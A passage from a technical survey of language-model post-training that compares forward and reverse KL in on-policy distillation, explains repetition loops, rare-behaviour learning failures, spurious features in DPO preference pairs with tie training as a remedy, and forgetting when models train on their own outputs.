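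A similar situation arises when several teachers disagree, because no student can match them all. Di and colleagues show that the best whole-response compromise under reverse KL depends on the continuations as well as the current token. Suppose two equally weighted teachers each give tokens *a* and *b* a probability of 0.5. They agree on what follows *a*, but after *b* one teacher gives two endings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other reverses them. The whole-response optimum raises the probability of *a* to 0.625 because the teachers disagree about what follows *b*. Matching the teachers token by token leaves it at 0.5.

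### Closer to the teacher, further from the goal

Neither version of the loss measures success at the task. In the A, B, C example, let the reward be 1 for C, 0.5 for A and 0 for B. The teacher's average reward is then 0.60 and the student's is 0.36. Reverse-KL training first moves probability from A mostly to B. When the student's probabilities for A, B and C reach 0.40, 0.59 and 0.01, the reverse KL has fallen, but the average reward has also fallen, to 0.21. The reward recovers only once the student starts writing C. Each response is one token long, so later terms cannot have caused the drop. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a step on the reverse KL can lower the reward even when the teacher is much better than the student. An idealised step on the forward KL would raise it.

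In long responses, the teacher's probabilities also depend on what the student has already written. Fu and colleagues describe a student that kept reasoning after reaching a valid answer, then repeated words such as "wait", and finally produced malformed text. The teacher's probabilities for many of these tokens stayed high. After a dozen repetitions of a phrase, even a good model gives another repetition the highest probability.

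*Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a fixed set of mathematics prompts, the share of responses with a repetition loop rose from 16.8% before on-policy distillation to 48.4% after it. One response contained "I hope it is correct" 149 times. When the researchers varied the length of loops taken from the student's responses, sixteen repetitions cut the divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63. When the teacher continued from the student's loops, choosing its most likely token at each step, it kept the loop going in 93% of cases.

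A low divergence can mean that the student has learned from the teacher, or that the student's text has become repetitive and the teacher predicts more of the same. Token-level training treats the text as fixed, so it doesn't directly reward the student for starting to repeat itself, and the cause of the increase in repetition is still a conjecture. But once repetition has started, this training does very little to stop it. Whole-response training can make repetition worse, because its bias towards later agreement with the teacher favours openings that lead to repetitive text.

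Agreement is a poor sign of success even without loops. Ma (2026), in *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation*, sorted the tokens in Qwen3-8B's mathematics solutions by whether a 32-billion-parameter teacher roughly agreed with them and whether the final answer was right. For about 68% of the tokens, the models agreed but the final answer was wrong. That share is high because the models agreed on 92% of all tokens, and wrong solutions were more common and 1.6 times as long. Comparing agreed tokens with disputed ones is more informative. Of the agreed tokens, 27% came from correct solutions, compared with 21% of the disputed ones, so agreement barely predicted the outcome.

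Weak teachers only partly explain why the teacher and student agree on tokens in failed solutions. On problems the teacher had solved in all four of its own attempts, the student was right 87% of the time, yet 15% of the student's tokens were still ones in failed solutions where the two agreed. A teacher that can solve a problem from the start may not be able to usefully correct a student's solution that has already gone wrong.

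Neither leaving failed solutions out of training nor contrasting them with successful ones reliably reduced this kind of agreement. According to Ma, the final answer shows that a solution failed and the divergence shows where the models differ, but neither shows the step after which the solution could no longer be rescued. To find that step, a developer would need either labels for individual steps or continuations by the teacher from different points in the student's text.

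One remedy that uses less computation is to stop generating once agreement between student and teacher has become uninformative. Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, end a response during training when the divergence stays low over many consecutive stretches of text. Across two small students, this cut the average training response from 1,480 tokens to 596 and raised average accuracy from 30.3% to 31.1%. The slight gain in accuracy suggests that the discarded text had neither helped nor hurt training much.

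A student's responses can grow longer whether it improves or gets worse. In *SimpleOPD* (2026), one student became modestly better at its tasks while its responses grew sharply and more of them hit the length limit. Another, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, showed both changes more strongly and became worse. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) reports that reverse KL on long student responses gave the best accuracy of any single setting, but also brought the student's entropy close to zero and its responses close to the length limit. Starting with short responses and lengthening them only while entropy stayed high enough kept most of the accuracy. Benchmark scores alone would not have shown the difference between these runs.

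### A few tokens drive the update

The sampled-token loss has further weaknesses because it uses only one token at each position. Fu and colleagues studied it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student and OpenThinker3-7B, a reasoning model built from it, as the teacher. At the start of training, most sampled tokens had a negative score, meaning the student gave them a higher probability than the teacher did. The few tokens with positive scores then had a large influence, and they were often filler words and short continuations that contributed little to the solution.

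The size of the updates is just as uneven. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, derive it for a closely related loss, half the squared log-ratio. The total size of a token's gradient on the logits is

$$2\,|r_l|\,\big(1-\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,y_{<l})\big),$$

so it is largest for tokens that the student considered unlikely and on which the teacher strongly disagrees. In their experiment, the 5% of tokens with the largest disagreement accounted for 54% of the summed gradient sizes. Concentration isn't necessarily bad, because these may be the tokens that matter. Giving still more weight to unlikely tokens improved several mathematics scores and lowered others.

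A negative score also doesn't show which token the student should generate instead. The alternatives that the student already considers most likely gain the most, as they do when DPO pushes down a rejected response. If the student in the A, B, C example generates A, B's logit rises 29 times as much as C's, although the teacher gives C a higher probability than B. Over many samples, the scores for B and C correct the direction of the update, but only if the student generates C often enough.

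Token-level matching can penalize a student for splitting text into tokens differently from the teacher, even when both would write the same text. Many reasoning models begin their output with a word in angle brackets that marks the start of their reasoning. In an example from Fu and colleagues, the student writes the opening bracket as its own token, while the teacher's first token contains the bracket and the first two letters of the word. The teacher therefore gives the bare bracket a low probability, and the student receives a penalty. Markers that end a response can cause the same problem.

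### Comparing more of the teacher's distribution

Fu and colleagues propose a fix that stays at the token level, so it keeps the lower variance bound. Their top-$k$ loss uses the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position instead of the student's. The student generates its training responses with top-$p$ sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. This keeps the responses closer to text the teacher can evaluate. Separately, masking excludes the troublesome markers from the loss.

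The scores below are percentages of problems solved, and the average covers five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Sampled token | 36.4 | 10.0 | 16.7 |
| Sampled token with masking | 40.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| Teacher's top 32 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Teacher's top 32 with masking | 41.5 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| Teacher model | 56.0 | 53.3 | 40.0 |

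Masking alone accounted for 4.3 of the 5.3 points gained, so most of the sampled-token loss's deficit arose because the two models write markers differently. The remaining point is weak evidence for the new loss, which beat the masked version on only one of the five benchmarks, AIME 2025, by three problems out of thirty.

Other results are more favourable to matching the teacher's top 32 tokens. When training alternated between mathematics and simulated household tasks, the mathematics average was 34.8% with the sampled token, 36.6% with masking and 41.7% with the top 32, which also beat masking on the larger benchmarks. On a simulated shopping task, the success rate rose from 50.0% to 57.8%. The teacher there was trained from the same base model as the student, so a mismatch in markers was unlikely. However, the sampled-token runs in these comparisons did not use top-$p$ sampling, which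 can improve both methods. In a test with 32 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, it raised the top-32 loss from 17.7% to 23.6% and the sampled token from 20.4% to 21.6%, so the top-32 loss scored higher only when both used top-$p$ sampling.

Yu and colleagues use the teacher's top tokens in a similar way and also limit penalties. Their formula turns a score $a$ into $2(e^{a/2}-1)$, which never falls below −2, so a single token to which the teacher assigns almost no probability can't dominate an update. In their hardest setting, the full method raised average accuracy from about 7% to 20% and shortened the average response from 22,395 tokens to 7,294.

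The restricted loss can reach zero while the student misses the goal. In the A, B, C example, a loss that uses only the teacher's top two tokens compares C with B and ignores A. If training can adjust the logits freely, this loss reaches zero when the student's probabilities for A, B and C are 0.86, 0.05 and 0.09. The ratio of B to C is then correct, but the student writes A more often than before. Using the teacher's top 32 tokens leaves out much less of its distribution, but the omitted tokens are the ones the teacher gives low probability, and the student may be overusing some of them. Adding the student's sampled token to the set would cover this case. Doing so raised the average to 42.9% in the mathematics-only run but lowered it to 26.9% in the mixed run, and Fu and colleagues do not explain why the results differ.

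Top-$p$ sampling also limits training on rare behaviours. A and B together hold 99% of the student's probability, so a 90% cut-off would keep the student from writing C during training. The teacher's top tokens would still include C at that position, but the student would get no practice at continuing after C as long as the cut-off excluded it.

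## Why a behaviour may fail to take hold

A training run can finish normally, with a falling loss, and leave the behaviour as rare as before. To check, a developer can sample from the trained student on new prompts and compare the behaviour's rate with its rates in the teacher and the untrained student. The loss rarely shows why training failed. Likelihood displacement may have made the chosen responses less likely, but often the training was unlikely to teach the behaviour from the start, because the data contained few examples of it, little of the training signal applied to it, or the preference pairs rewarded something else.

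### The student never writes it

When a student samples both responses in a preference pair, training can only compare responses the student already produces. In the A, B, C example, the student writes C 1% of the time, so C appears in about 2% of pairs and about 8% of sets of eight samples. It takes about 300 samples per prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing C at least once.

A pair also needs a response without the behaviour. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *DIAG*, study the same problem in mathematics, where they train a student through repeated rounds of DPO on its own correct and incorrect solutions. A problem is usable only if the student's $K$ sampled solutions include at least one of each. If the student solves it with probability $p$, the chance of this is

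$$1-p^K-(1-p)^K.$$

The formula works equally well with "shows the behaviour" in place of "is correct":

| Probability of the behaviour | 2 samples | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 8% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 57% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 57% | 97% |

The share of prompts that produce a usable pair, which Chen and colleagues call the yield, is therefore a good first diagnostic. It has to be calculated from counts for each prompt, because the average rate of the behaviour can mislead. A student that always shows the behaviour on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others has an average rate of 1% but a yield of zero.

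The yield also changes during training. As a student improves, it solves some problems every time and still fails others every time, and neither kind produces pairs. DIAG therefore rewrites the set of problems after every round. It spends a share $\lambda(1-\rho)$ of the next round's budget on random topics, where $\rho$ is the last yield and $\lambda$ a constant, so a low yield leads to a wider search. The rest goes to topics that have produced many usable pairs. A topic with $N$ attempts and $C$ usable problems gets the score

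$$\frac{C+\kappa\bar p}{N+\kappa},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average over all topics and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the score leans towards that average. This keeps a topic with two unlucky attempts from dropping to zero. For each chosen topic, a large teacher model sees a problem that the student got wrong, along with the wrong solution, and writes a new problem that tests the same mistake.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the student, DIAG's yield rose from about 0.59 to 0.83 over ten rounds, while the yield from two fixed sets of problems fell to about 0.55. In the main experiment, DIAG raised the student's average score on eight benchmarks from 48.4 to 52.8, compared with 49.7 and 50.9 for the fixed sets. The number of usable pairs explains only part of DIAG's lead. When Chen and colleagues gave every method about 8,000 usable pairs, DIAG scored 50.7 and repeated DPO on a fixed set scored 49.7.

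DIAG helps less when the student never shows the behaviour. It builds new problems only from failures on problems that the student also solved at least once, so if the student never succeeds, DIAG can use only its random search. It also needs a reliable way to check each response, which is easy for a numerical answer but much harder for a trait such as candour. When a behaviour is this rare, the developer can look for prompts that produce it more often, or have the teacher write the chosen responses.

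### The update barely reaches rare tokens

Token-level distillation can avoid part of the sampling problem, because a teacher that reports its full distribution gives a probability for C whether or not the student writes it. How far this moves the student depends on the divergence. With $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ as the student's and teacher's probabilities of token $v$, a gradient step changes the token's logit in proportion to

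$$q(v)-p(v)\quad\text{(forward KL)},\qquad p(v)\Big[\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big]\quad\text{(reverse KL)}.$$

Reverse KL multiplies the whole correction by the student's own probability. This is why the first step in the example raises C's logit about ten times as much under forward KL. If C starts out rarer still, with B taking up the difference, the gap becomes much larger:

| Starting probability of C | Push, forward KL | Push, reverse KL | Steps to reach 0.25, forward KL | Steps to reach 0.25, reverse KL |
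|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.047 | 6 | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.0009 | 12 | about 800 |

(The step counts assume freely adjustable logits, exact divergences and a step size of 1.)

Strauss and colleagues prove that this difference is general. If a token starts at a very small probability $p_0$, the time forward KL takes grows at most as fast as $\log(1/p_0)$. For reverse KL, the time grows at least as fast as $(1/p_0)^a$, apart from a logarithmic factor, where $a = 1/(1+\ln(|\mathcal V|-1))$ and $|\mathcal V|$ is the vocabulary size. The exponent $a$ is 0.59 for three tokens but only 0.08 for a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, such as Qwen3's. The theorem therefore guarantees far less for a real model than the example suggests, and the evidence for a difference in practice comes from experiments.

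One experiment tested whether a student could learn names it initially considered very unlikely, using programming interfaces newer than the student. The test set had 480 short programs, each stopping just before the name of one of 96 Python functions and classes that 14 libraries had released between October 2024 and April 2025. The student was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, from September 2024, and the teacher was Qwen3-8B-Base after further training on the new interfaces. On prompts where the student had initially given the first token of the correct name a probability of at most 0.001, forward KL quickly brought the student to the teacher's rate of correct names. An equal mixture of forward and reverse KL did about as well. Reverse KL was much slower, and so was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both models with their average but, like reverse KL, scales each token's training signal by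 the student's probability for that token.

All four losses used the full vocabulary, so a shortage of samples cannot explain the result. A developer can run the same check on any behaviour by tracking the probability of the token that begins it. If the overall divergence falls while this probability stays near zero, training is correcting other tokens, and adding some forward KL is a sensible fix.

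Forward KL is not always the better choice, though. Strauss and colleagues also distilled mathematical reasoning into two small students that could already solve 13.0% and 23.3% of the test problems. Reverse KL matched or beat forward KL with every teacher, and its lead grew with the size of the teacher. The tokens that gained most under forward KL were often ones to which the student had assigned low probability. The difference probably arises because forward KL pushes a small student to begin arguments in the teacher's style that it cannot finish. A developer who uses forward KL to install a behaviour therefore needs to check that the student can sustain it beyond the first few words.

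The sampled-token loss further weakens the signal for rare tokens. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the student samples a token with probability $p$ and score $a$, one small update changes $p$ by the step size times a factor between $|a|\,p(1-p)^2$ and $2|a|\,p(1-p)^2$. The student seldom samples rare tokens, and when it does, the update barely changes their probability, even if the teacher very strongly prefers them.

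Training at such positions can remove an old behaviour before the student learns a new one. In a simulation with two very different distributions, repeated sampled-token updates eliminated the student's top token and moved its probability to other tokens, while the teacher's top token stayed near zero probability. The same thing happened when Zhang and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, because the two models end their responses with different special tokens. The student unlearned its own end token without learning the teacher's, so its responses became too long and repetitive. Giving both models the same end token, or leaving end tokens out of the loss, fixed the problem.

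They propose two measurements for finding these positions. The first, coverage, is the student's total probability on the smallest set of tokens that holds 90% of the teacher's probability. When they compared the student before and after training on fixed text, it had moved away from the teacher mostly at positions with low coverage. But coverage can be high even when a behaviour is missing. In the A, B, C example, the 90% set contains all three responses, so coverage is 100% even though the student hardly ever writes C. The second measurement is the share of the teacher's probability on tokens that are more than six times as likely under the teacher as under the student. It detects the missing behaviour in the example, where the share is 50%, all of it from C.

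Their method applies forward KL over the teacher's top 16 tokens wherever coverage is below 20% or the underestimated share is above 30%, and keeps the sampled-token loss everywhere else. With students that started as base models, it raised average accuracy on four sets of competition problems from 15.8% to 18.1% for a 1.7B student, from 25.0% to 27.5% for a 4B student and from 28.4% to 30.1% for an 8B student. Using forward KL at every position did no better. Most of the gain in programming came from the hardest of three benchmarks, which is consistent with forward KL helping most on problems a student cannot yet solve.

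Updates can also fail because all positions share the same parameters, so training on one position changes the probabilities at others. When Zhang and colleagues updated a model on one position alone, the sampled token's probability moved in the direction of its score almost every time. With whole batches, it did so only about half the time, no better than chance. In one selection of 200 positions, a single mismatched end token accounted for 32% of the total influence that positions had on one another. Comparing a token's probability before and after one full-batch update shows whether it still moves in the direction of its score.

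### The teacher is too different or has nothing new to teach

A teacher can only pass on a behaviour that it shows. If a prompted teacher writes C 2% of the time on the training prompts, a student that matches it perfectly will also write C 2% of the time. This can easily happen when the prompt is a constitution, since many ordinary requests never touch on the conduct it describes. Measuring the teacher's rate on the training prompts with and without the extra text takes little effort and should come before any change to the loss.

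A teacher may score higher than its student on benchmarks and still have nothing new to teach it. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student from DeepSeek's R1-Distill family. The 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored much higher than the student but taught it little. The student learned much more from a version of that 7B model with additional reinforcement learning, and closed a larger share of the gap to its teacher. A pair of Qwen3 teachers produced the same contrast.

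In a reverse-distillation test, Li and colleagues used JustRL-1.5B, the 1.5B model after reinforcement learning, as the student and its checkpoint from before that training as the teacher. The student lost almost exactly what reinforcement learning had added. When they replaced the teacher with the 7B model, which scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, the student declined to the same level along a nearly identical path. The two teachers apparently made very similar predictions on the student's text despite their difference in size. The 7B model's extra ability appeared when it generated its own text, and its next-token probabilities on the student's text did not convey this ability.

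A practical way to test whether a teacher has something new to offer is to compare it with an older or weaker related model. If distilling from either one has the same effect, the difference between them is not reaching the student. One response to this problem is Direct-OPD, which transfers only the change that training made in a teacher.

A behaviour may also fail to take hold because the teacher and student are too different. Li and colleagues distilled two 4-billion-parameter teachers of similar ability into Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One was the standard Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode off, and the other was the 4B base model after reinforcement learning. The student learned more from the second, whose predictions were closer to its own from the start. Li and colleagues measured this closeness as overlap, the share of the $k$ most likely tokens at a given position that the two models have in common.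 The overlap eventually became similar for both teachers, but the difference in the student's accuracy remained.

Overlap is also useful for monitoring a run. When the 1.5B R1-Distill student learned from JustRL-1.5B, overlap rose from 72% to 91% and the student closed more than 80% of the gap to its teacher. With the 7B teacher, overlap stayed flat and accuracy did not improve. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison and found the same pattern with their coverage measure. But high overlap does not guarantee success, because overlap also stays high when both models predict more repetition.

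The 7B teacher's failure is puzzling because its scores separated correct responses from incorrect ones about as well as the successful teacher's did. For a randomly chosen pair of student responses, one correct and one incorrect, the 7B teacher's average token score was higher for the correct one about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. Li and colleagues suggest that the 7B teacher's corrections at different positions point in different directions and largely cancel, but they did not test this directly. Zhang and colleagues measured interference between positions, which makes this explanation more plausible but does not show that cancellation caused the failure.

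Another of their results helps explain why rare behaviours are hard to distil. Training only on the tokens in both models' top 16 worked as well as training on the student's whole top 16, while training on tokens in only one model's top 16 worked much less well. The shared tokens held 97% to 99% of both models' probability, so successful distillation in these experiments mostly shifted probability among continuations that were already likely under the student. That may be enough for mathematics, but a behaviour like C starts outside the shared set, where the reverse KL they used has little effect.

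The most effective remedy they tested was to fine-tune the student on the teacher's text first. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 200,000 responses from Qwen3-4B, then ran on-policy distillation with about 30,000 further prompts. This student started with much higher overlap, trained more smoothly and finished well ahead of one that skipped the first stage. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the fine-tuned student also saw far more of the teacher's output. Fine-tuning first helps because the SFT loss is a sampled version of forward KL, so it raises the probability of rare tokens in proportion to how often the teacher uses them. The student then writes those tokens often enough for on-policy training to refine their use.

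The order of the two stages matters for rare behaviours because on-policy distillation can narrow the range of outputs a student produces. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, sampled-token distillation raised a fine-tuned 4B student's average accuracy from 47.0% to 50.8%, but its estimated chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts fell from 71.5% to 67.2%. A behaviour that appears only occasionally after fine-tuning may therefore disappear during distillation.

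Choosing prompts that match the teacher's training can help too. Li and colleagues got better results from the same mathematics problems just by putting them in the instruction format used to train the teacher. Using problems from the teacher's training also helped, but it made the student's outputs much less varied, so they recommend mixing in other prompts.

### The pairs teach something else

Preference training can also teach the student the wrong difference between chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen responses show the intended behaviour but are also longer, the student can widen every margin by favouring length, without learning the behaviour. This risk is greatest when the label records only which model wrote a response, as in the OLMo 3 pairs, where the chosen response always comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B.

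Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much an irrelevant feature reveals about such labels. Suppose the model behind the chosen responses uses a feature, such as headings, in a share $p_c$ of its responses, and the model behind the rejected ones uses it in a share $p_r$. Someone who sees only this feature, and guesses when the two responses are alike, can pick out the chosen response with accuracy

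$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

With shares of 90% and 30%, the accuracy is 80%, and collecting more pairs from the same two models does not reduce it. An average over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. Suppose the first model uses headings in 90% of its mathematics answers and 30% of its other answers, and the second does the reverse. With equal numbers of mathematics and other answers, both models average 60%, so headings seem uninformative. But within each subject, the presence or absence of headings identifies the chosen response 80% of the time, and a language model can easily tell the subjects apart.

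To test the effect, Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset in which many models had written the responses and a language-model judge had ranked them. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with pairs from one larger and one smaller model. DPO on the original data raised a 1B OLMo 2 model's average score on four benchmarks from 38.8% to 43.6%. DPO on the two-model data lowered the score by 0.1 points, averaged over several choices of models. Yet training looked more successful on the two-model data, where margins were larger and the share of correctly ordered pairs was about 27% higher.

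In the two-model pairs, length or formatting often showed which model had written each response. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, by a median of 510 characters. One pair of OLMo 2 models had almost no difference in length and still gave poor results, so Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on formatting alone, such as bold text and hash marks in answers to school mathematics problems. The classifier scored a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for that pair of models, and 100% of the time for another.

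A developer can run this kind of classifier before any training. If it can predict the labels from formatting and length alone, DPO can reach a low loss without learning the behaviour. A high score suggests that training may fail but doesn't prove it, because the student may still learn the behaviour alongside the formatting. Curci and colleagues did not retrain with the formatting differences removed, so they have not shown that these differences caused the poor results.

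Another test used a broader mix of sources, with nine models of different strengths writing the responses and no judge. The average gain rose from 0.6 points with the two-model data to 1.5 for one student, from 0.8 to 2.0 for another and from 0.2 to 0.5 for a third, with no real difference for a fourth. All four results remained well below those with the original data. In character training, the two sources could be the same model with and without the constitution, which would remove differences between model families but not the constitution's incidental effects.

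Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse how DPO picks up these features. They use a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features, up to a normalising constant. Some features determine a response's quality, while spurious ones only correlate with it in the training data. If chosen responses have more of a spurious feature on average than rejected ones, the first update gives that feature weight. Even without an average difference, a spurious feature can gain weight by correlating with one that determines quality. More data of the same kind does not remove this weight, which does harm when the correlation changes after training.

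Whether DPO gives weight to a spurious feature depends on how the responses are labelled. If judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and depend only on features that the policy represents exactly, a spurious feature adds no information about the label once those features are known. With enough varied pairs, DPO's optimum gives it no weight. Labels that record the source of a response break this condition, because the source's habits predict the label.

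Their remedy is tie training. A tie is a pair of responses that are equally good and differ only in spurious features, with one of them labelled as chosen at random. Averaged over both labels, the loss for a tie with margin $m$ is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big].$$

The loss on a tied pair is lowest at a margin of 0, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.13 at a margin of 2. Training on ties therefore pushes the student's reliance on the spurious features towards zero. In the simplified policy, it does not directly change the student's reliance on the features that matter.

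Developers can also use ties to test what the student has learned. They take a response that shows the behaviour, change only its length or formatting, and compute the margin between the two versions. A large margin means that the student has learned to prefer one version for its length or formatting. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses this margin to choose which ties to train on. The method first runs DPO without ties, then selects the ties with the largest margins in either direction, since a tie with a margin of zero would provide no training signal. It then trains a new model on the original pairs and the selected ties.

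In one experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned to recommend one of two hotels. The better choice depended on price, distance and star rating. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, tended to favour the better hotel in training and the worse one in testing. The model chose correctly in 74.6% of tests with 500 randomly selected ties and in 92.1% with 500 high-margin ties. In a harder task, the safer response to a request usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in testing. Using high-margin ties instead of random ones raised accuracy on this task from 59.3% to 68.4%.

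In both tasks, the researchers created the spurious features themselves and could change them without affecting anything else. With real data, a developer first has to notice the feature, then alter it without changing the behaviour. Changing the length of a response is fairly easy, but removing a teacher's formal tone without weakening its candour is much harder. Commenters on a post about the method, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, raise another limit. If the developer can judge only whether a response looks good on careful inspection, ties can reduce the student's reliance on what looks good at a glance, but they cannot teach it to prefer what is actually good.

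Random labels also counteract the bias in the original pairs without removing it. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a method for updating a model's factual knowledge, instead labels all its style-only pairs in one direction, to cancel the average style difference between chosen and rejected responses. This removes the bias more directly if the effect of the style-only pairs matches that of the original bias. It does not remove a correlation between style and fact across pairs, so the method also limits how far training moves the model.

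## When a model's own outputs are safe to train on

If pairs from two different models can teach a student irrelevant habits, an obvious remedy is to train it on its own responses, which already have its style and typical length. Such data might be safe in one or more of three senses: they help the student learn the wanted behaviour, leave its other abilities intact, or carry no unwanted trait.

A student's text cannot improve the student by itself. Suppose the developer samples responses from the current student and raises each one's log-probability in proportion to a fixed weight $w(y)$. The average update is

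$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[w(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[w(y)\big].$$

The update is zero if every response has the same weight, because the average on the right is then a constant. If correct responses have a weight of 1 and the rest 0, the update raises the student's success rate. The weights contain all the corrective information, so it matters a great deal who or what sets them.

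A model's own text can be used in training in four main ways. It can be graded token by token by a teacher, used as the rejected response in a preference pair, used as the chosen response, or imitated directly by the student.

### Text that a teacher grades

In on-policy distillation, the teacher's probabilities provide the correction. When the teacher is a copy of the student with a solution in its prompt, much of the correction can come from the way a worked example changes the teacher's behaviour, rather than from the solution to the student's problem. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, tested this by giving the teacher a worked solution to a different problem, along with a statement that it was not a hint. On the 2025 AIME problems, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 21.0% to 42.9%, compared with 32.2% for the matching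 solution. However, physics solutions lowered accuracy and led to endless repetition.

A teacher with no extra information did far more damage. When Qwen3-4B's teacher saw only the problem, the student's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 23.2% to 1.2%. A frozen copy of the student with the same prompt has, in theory, nothing to correct, so any small mismatch between the two copies, such as in prompt wording, would make up the entire training signal.

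### On-policy data and forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) make the best-known argument that training on self-generated text preserves a model's other abilities, in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and GRPO. When SFT and GRPO models performed equally well on the new task, the GRPO models had kept more of their earlier abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, measured on the new task. A curve based on this divergence alone explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

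Shenfeld and colleagues then tested the effect of the text's source separately from the effect of negative examples. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, freshly sampled throughout training, preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO. Training with SimPO, a preference loss without a reference model, on fixed pairs from outside sources caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

On-policy sampling helps because it reweights responses the model already gives, which keeps the model close to its starting point. Other methods can do this too. In a small image-classification task with many acceptable answers, Shenfeld and colleagues computed the correct labels that required the least change to the network. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

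*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) kept the teacher fixed and varied the learning rate, the direction of the KL divergence, and whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. With Llama students, average scores on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. Who wrote the text made much less difference. On an arithmetic task, training on the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every matched comparison, but training on the student's own text helped students solve harder versions of the task.

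The teacher matters too, even when the student writes all the text. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, trained five base models on mathematics and tested them on seven other benchmarks. These are the results for Qwen3-8B-Base:

| Training | Mathematics | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 51.4% |
| SFT | 47.3% | 48.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 52.1% |
| Distillation from the SFT model | 44.3% | 47.2% |
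| Distillation from the reinforcement learning model | 45.5% | 52.1% |
| Distillation from a copy that sees the solution | 28.3% | 51.3% |

The last three rows all use on-policy text. The student of the SFT model forgot, as its teacher had, but the student of the reinforcement learning model did not. The student taught by the copy that saw the solution kept its other abilities but learned no mathematics, so that run was safe in only one of the three senses.

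These findings are compatible if forgetting depends mainly on how far, and in what direction, training moves the student. In the experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, both kinds of text moved the student towards the same teacher, which would explain why they caused similar forgetting. In the comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues, SFT and reinforcement learning led towards different models. Xu and colleagues found that change in the student's predictions on unrelated tasks tracked forgetting more consistently than change on the training task did. Distilling a larger base model into Qwen3-8B changed its predictions on mathematics about a sixth as much as reinforcement learning did, but changed its predictions elsewhere more than twice as much and lowered its score on the other benchmarks by a point.

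### When dense grading does harm

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. They compared GRPO with SDPO, a self-distillation method whose teacher sees feedback or, as here, a correct solution. After all four stages, GRPO had raised accuracy on AIME problems from 32.7% to 57.3% and on tool use from 48.9% to 57.7%. SDPO with a frozen teacher reached 56.4% on AIME after the first stage, but finished at 34.4% on AIME and 9.9% on tool use.

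A teacher that slowly followed the student did even worse. After the third stage, the student scored close to zero on every benchmark and endlessly repeated `\boxed`, the command that marks a final answer in mathematics. The first two stages had required this command, but the third did not. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to a feedback loop in which the student writes the command too often, the teacher comes to give it a high probability, and the next update makes the student write it even more.

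SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's, which seriously confounds the comparison between them. Given what Piskorz and colleagues found, the learning rate could explain much of the forgetting. The evidence about the teacher is stronger because it comes from runs that all used SDPO. When Wang and colleagues refreshed the teacher once every ten steps instead of continuously, while matching the total amount of updating, the average score after mathematics training rose from 65.3% to 71.8%.

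They also prove that a solution-informed teacher generally moves the student further than is needed to match the teacher's success rate. In the A, B, C example, suppose that B and C are both correct and the teacher gives them a combined probability of 0.80. The policy closest to the student with the same success rate has probabilities of about 0.20, 0.77 and 0.03 for A, B and C, and its KL divergence from the student is 0.53. The teacher's divergence is 1.72 because it also makes C more likely than B. The extra divergence of 1.18 is unnecessary and may cause forgetting if the developer only wants correct answers, but it is the purpose of training if the developer wants C in particular.

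### Lost expressions of uncertainty

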